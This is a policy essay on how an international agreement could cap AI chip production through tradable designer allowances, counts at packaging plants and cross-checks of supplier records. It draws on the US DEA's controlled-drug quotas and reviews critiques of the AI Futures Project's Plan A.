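An agreement could combine the three designs, because the quota holder doesn't have to be the party that signs the treaty or the company whose output inspectors count. In the most natural combination, states would sign the treaty, packaging plants would count the chips, and designers would hold tradable allowances. Only the designers' allowances would limit production, while states and packaging plants would help enforce them.

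### How the combined design would work

Each member state would pass a law forbidding plants on its territory to release an AI chip without an allowance, and an international register would record how many allowances each designer holds. Suppose a designer has allowances for 500,000 chips and orders 200,000 from TSMC. When TSMC has packaged the first 50,000, it reports them to the register, which cancels 50,000 allowances before the chips leave the plant. The designer can then sell 100,000 allowances to a competitor and still have 350,000, more than enough for the rest of its order.

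If a plant released chips without allowances, its government would have to prosecute it, and the other members would hold that government responsible if it didn't. The European Community's later milk rules split the work similarly, with farmers owing the levy and dairies collecting it.

| Level | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| States sign the treaty | Courts, police and customs officers | A government that wants more chips may look away |
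| Packaging plants count chips | A physical count at a few sites | Plants have to admit inspectors and delay shipments |
| Designers hold allowances | Trade, and a limit on each designer's growth | Disputes over who designed a chip and what newcomers get |

TSMC would do worse than under a foundry quota, because it would have to admit inspectors without receiving the scarcity rent. Designers could pay it a fee. At $100 per chip and a cap of 10 million chips, the packaging plants would receive $1 billion a year. Designers might also bribe the plants. An allowance is worth $15,000 in the earlier example, so a designer could offer a plant up to that much for each chip it left out of the count.

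If Washington and Beijing barred American and Chinese companies from trading allowances with each other, the world would in effect have two national quotas, each with its own market.

### Checking one company's records against another's

Inspectors would have several sets of records for the same chips. Suppose a designer declares 1 million chips for the year, each with 8 memory stacks, so it should have used 8 million stacks. The memory makers report that they shipped it 8.6 million. The extra 600,000 stacks are enough for another 75,000 chips, so the designer would have to explain where they went.

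It may have a good explanation. Some packages fail after the plant has attached the memory, and the stacks are lost with them. Others are still in production at the end of the year. If output is steady, these unfinished chips cancel out, because the year also began with some, but if output is growing they don't. The designer may also have put more memory into storage. With some hypothetical figures, the account might look like this:

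| Explanation | Stacks | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent of packages failed | 247,000 | Count the failed packages before the plant destroys them |
| 24,000 more chips were in production in December than in January | 192,000 | See whether the chips come out over the next two months |
| The designer added to its stock of memory | 100,000 | Count the stacks in the warehouse |
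| Unexplained | 61,000 | Enough for about 7,600 chips |

A failure rate of 4 per cent instead of 3 would more than cover the unexplained stacks. But a designer that overstated its failure rate by one percentage point could hide the memory for over 10,000 chips, so inspectors would want to see the failed packages. The original figure of 75,000 also assumes that any hidden chips have as much memory as the declared ones. If the hidden chips had 4 stacks each, there could be 150,000 of them.

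Logic dies provide another check. If each chip contains two dies and the foundry delivered 2.15 million good ones, the die count also leaves 75,000 chips unaccounted for. Spare memory can't become chips without spare dies, so a surplus of memory alone is probably stock. A matching surplus of both could mean failed packages or hidden chips, and inspectors would do well to start there.

These checks fail if the companies collude. If the memory makers left the 600,000 stacks out of their records, their total would match the designer's and the check would find nothing. The foundry would also have to hide the dies. Suppose the fraud needs a designer, a foundry and a memory maker, and each has a 20 per cent chance that an employee reports it. If those risks are independent, the chance of a report from at least one company is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

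The three companies' records would be far from independent if a single government ordered all three to lie. Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix are based in three different jurisdictions, but Huawei and SMIC are both in China, and their memory supplier could be too. Samsung makes memory and also runs a foundry, so it could keep a consistent set of false records on its own. Comparing records is therefore much better at catching a company that cheats alone than a state that cheats with its whole industry.

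Records get much worse once chips leave their first buyer, though a production cap depends less on these later records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, a more than fivefold range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls China's total computing power an unanswered question and tries to estimate it from chip supply in one article and from the needs of Chinese AI models in another.

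### When two sets of quotas don't match

Negotiators might want to give quotas to both chip designers and foundries, so that one set would still apply if the other failed. But each chip would then need quota from both its designer and its foundry, and the two companies' quotas might not match.

Suppose the cap is 10 million chips. TSMC has a quota of 8 million and Samsung one of 2 million. Designers also hold 10 million in total, but those that use TSMC hold 9 million and those that use Samsung hold 1 million. Each foundry can make only the smaller of its own quota and its customers' allowances:

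min(8, 9) + min(2, 1) = 9 million chips

TSMC's customers are left with a million allowances they can't use, while Samsung has spare quota for a million chips that its customers aren't allowed to order. With the earlier example's figures, the price rises from $40,000 to $43,000. Samsung could sell its spare quota to TSMC if the agreement allowed it. Otherwise, some designers would have to adapt their chips to Samsung's process, which can easily take more than a year.

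The totals might differ too. If foundries could make 10 million chips but designers could order only 8 million, buyers would get 8 million at $46,000 each. Designers would keep the whole rent of $168 billion, and the foundries' quotas would be worth nothing because there would be more than anyone needed. Foundries and designers would therefore each lobby for their own quotas to be the tighter ones.

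A looser second limit would avoid most of this. If TSMC's ceiling were 9.6 million and Samsung's 2.4 million, designers could use their full allowance of 10 million, and output still couldn't pass 12 million if the allowances failed. The margin would need regular review as customers moved between foundries.

Paired quotas have been used longest for medicines, but other industries have had them too. American CFC producers needed two kinds of allowance for every tonne they made, and most of Alaska's crab had to go to a processor with unused quota.

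### American quotas on controlled drugs

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) limits the production of "Schedule II" drugs, which have medical uses but carry a high risk of abuse. They include morphine, oxycodone and the stimulants prescribed for ADHD. *Bound by Quota* (Wosińska and Graham, 2026) describes three kinds of quota, all measured in kilograms. A national ceiling limits how much of each substance the country may make in a year. Manufacturing quotas divide the ceiling among the plants that make the active ingredient, and procurement quotas limit how much of it other plants may buy to turn into tablets or injections.

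They illustrate the system with hydromorphone, a painkiller. Their national ceiling is close to the real one, but they invented the plants' figures.

| Quota for hydromorphone | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| National ceiling | 2,000 |
| Two plants that make the ingredient | 1,600 |
| Three plants that turn it into medicine | 1,460 |

One of the ingredient makers exports the other 140 kilograms directly. The two makers also need quota to buy 2,000 kilograms of oripavine, the controlled substance from which they make hydromorphone. An auditor could use the ratio of oripavine to hydromorphone much as a chip inspector would use memory stacks. If the makers bought 2,500 kilograms of oripavine instead of 2,000, they should have about 400 kilograms more hydromorphone.

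#### How the figures are set

The law requires the ceiling to cover the country's medical, scientific and industrial needs, its exports and a reserve. DEA relies heavily on past sales, along with estimates of medical need from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For five opioids, a 2018 law also requires DEA to subtract an estimate of how much people divert or misuse. DEA's slide deck *APQ AAN and Individual Quotas* adds that the agency looks at each ingredient maker's market share, yields, losses and stocks, and at its customers' procurement quotas.

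Plants that make finished medicines apply by 1 April of the year before, and ingredient makers by 1 May. DEA usually proposes the ceilings in the autumn and settles them in December or early January. DEA received 5,044 comments on its proposal for 2026, many of them about shortages. Dividing the ceilings among plants takes roughly 4,000 decisions a year, and many plants get only part of their quota at first and have to apply again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DEA missed its own deadlines for answering manufacturers in every year from 2001 to 2014, according to Pain News Network's *DEA Missed Deadline for Opioid Production Quotas. Will It Worsen Shortages?*

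A chip agreement would have far fewer quota holders, but it would face similar delays. In 2024 the DEA tried releasing procurement quotas every quarter and gave up within months, after late decisions and other problems put morphine supplies at risk. An AI chip takes longer than a quarter to make, so a designer with a quarterly allowance would have to start production before knowing how many chips it could have.

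#### Diversion from factories

Brookings' *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* (2026) argues that diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal use, happens after the drugs leave the factory, in distribution, prescribing and pharmacies. The Justice Department's inspector general made nine recommendations after reviewing the DEA's response to the opioid crisis, and none proposed using quotas against diversion.

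This suggests that little escapes from the factories, but it isn't a measurement, and quotas may not be the reason. Drug factories also have to register with DEA, keep detailed records, meet security standards and submit to inspections. During the opioid epidemic, DEA approved large increases in the ceilings, so manufacturers could obey their quotas while far too many pills reached the public. Similarly, companies could legally make and sell the smuggled Nvidia chips before anyone diverted them.

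#### The stimulant shortages

ADHD stimulants have been hard to get since October 2022. Prescriptions for Adderall had been rising steadily, and an important factory had production problems. Patients then switched to Concerta and Vyvanse, which also ran short. The DEA and the FDA pointed out that manufacturers had used only about 70 per cent of their amphetamine quota in 2022. DEA (2026) still says that shortages may have causes outside its control, such as quality problems and disrupted supply chains.

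The 70 per cent figure is good evidence that the quotas issued that year were large enough in total, but not that the right companies had them. A company whose factory breaks down can't use its quota, but it has a reason to keep it, because DEA bases future quotas partly on past production. A competitor with an idle production line can't make more without additional quota, and DEA believes it can't simply take quota away from the first company. Procurement quotas add a second problem. As Wosińska and Graham explain, a company may get permission to buy more of an ingredient and still be unable to increase output because the ingredient makers' quotas haven't risen to match.

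Quotas therefore probably didn't start the shortages, but they made recovery slower. Both main critical accounts come from Brookings, so they aren't independent, but the pattern also fits other drugs. Brookings notes that injectable products use less than 5 per cent of the relevant substances' quotas, yet morphine, hydromorphone and fentanyl injections have been in shortage since 2017.

Past sales also become a poor guide to demand once a quota limits them. If patients want 120 kilograms and the ceiling is 100, recorded sales can't exceed 100, so next year's demand looks like 100 again. A chip agreement that adjusted designers' shares by past sales would repeat this error and hurt growing companies most. When Vyvanse lost its market exclusivity in August 2023, its sales fell only modestly, although similar brands usually lose 75 to 85 per cent of their volume within six months. Wosińska and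 Graham infer that the DEA had given the quota to the brand's maker instead of its new competitors.

DEA can raise a ceiling during the year, but it adjusted only 20 of the 383 it issued from 2021 to 2025, and six of those changes were cuts. It raised the 2026 ceilings for amphetamine, methylphenidate and hydromorphone on 10 November, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Eyes Siegfried USA for Bulk Controlled Drug Production*. A batch of active ingredient typically takes three to four months to make, so most of the extra medicine can't reach patients before 2027.

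The agency does sometimes coordinate the stages. DEA's *Adjustment to the Aggregate Production Quota for Lisdexamfetamine and d-Amphetamine* (2025) changed both the ceiling for Vyvanse's active ingredient and the ceiling for the amphetamine used to make it. In 2026 DEA also proposed that applicants name their suppliers and say how long each production step takes, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Proposes Changes to Drug Quota Applications*.

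Wosińska and Graham would go further and abolish procurement quotas that serve mainly to monitor companies. They would also let manufacturers carry unused quota into the next year. Abolishing those procurement quotas would bring the drug system closer to the combined design for chips, in which memory makers and foundries report what they ship but only designers need allowances. Carrying quota over is riskier for chips than for drugs, because a country could save up several years' worth and use it all at once.

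### Plan A

The best-known proposal to control several stages of chip production together is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a future in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It recommends this plan rather than predicting it.

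Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the chip controls in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would jointly tell chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and factories such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, to send chips only to licensed customers. Auditors from both countries would check that they did, and all the chips would go to data centres that the other country could inspect.

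These instructions restrict where chips go but set no quota for any company, so there are no separate quotas for designers and foundries that could stop matching. But Plan A also lets the world's computing power keep growing. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that companies could quickly turn the extra chips to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up from the project, accepts that a version of the plan could limit computing power instead of algorithms and says this would be easier to enforce. That version would need production limits and someone to hold them.

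#### Finding the chips that already exist

Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from Nvidia, TSMC and others would help trace the rest. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress would be in large data centres.

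Alexander concludes that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips would be under inspection, but that figure may be too high. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power before a deal (an 80 per cent interval). Alexander's figure is a share of China's chips, while the project's is a share of the world's computing power. If China had 10 per cent of the world's computing power, 1.4 per cent of the world total would be 14 per cent of China's. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, and American sales records would be a poor guide to where those chips are. The project acknowledges substantial uncertainty about hidden chips.

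#### Who would settle disagreements?

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to allow. At one point in the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they compromise. Plan A would also let each country destroy the other's newer data centres if the agreement broke down. 1a3orn doubts that either government would accept that risk without first knowing how they would settle disputes.

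One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author added that even loose bargaining would be better than the present situation if each side could see the other's research. That defence is reasonable for a rare and important question about training methods, but weaker for chip quotas. Quotas require a new figure for each holder every year and a ruling whenever somebody disputes whether a chip counts, which is too many decisions for two presidents to settle directly.

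#### Political obstacles

Alexander calls control of the chip supply easy, partly because the companies outside the United States and China are in "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and their industries' profits. The American president would also need Congress, the courts and private companies to cooperate. More broadly, Friedman argues that inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises but can't give it a reason to keep them as the balance of power changes.

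Friedman cites the project's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. He says individual authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 per cent, while 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo responds to doubts about other countries by saying that negotiators could win them over with money, data centres or a say in how AI develops. That may persuade a country with no AI industry, such as Mongolia, but Taiwan and South Korea already have something valuable to lose.

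Alexander also answers critics who say chip controls would create a surveillance state. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he compares the controls to the rules for controlled drugs, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He concedes that the drug rules cause a lot of paperwork and occasional severe shortages, but notes that a month's supply of the sedative Xanax still costs only $14. Xanax is a good comparison for registration and inspection, but as a Schedule IV drug it has no production quota. Adderall has one, so it is a better guide to what a cap on chips might do.

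Friedman would prefer to start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules. For chips, governments could first count finished packages and compare the totals with memory makers' records, then introduce designers' allowances once the figures agreed.
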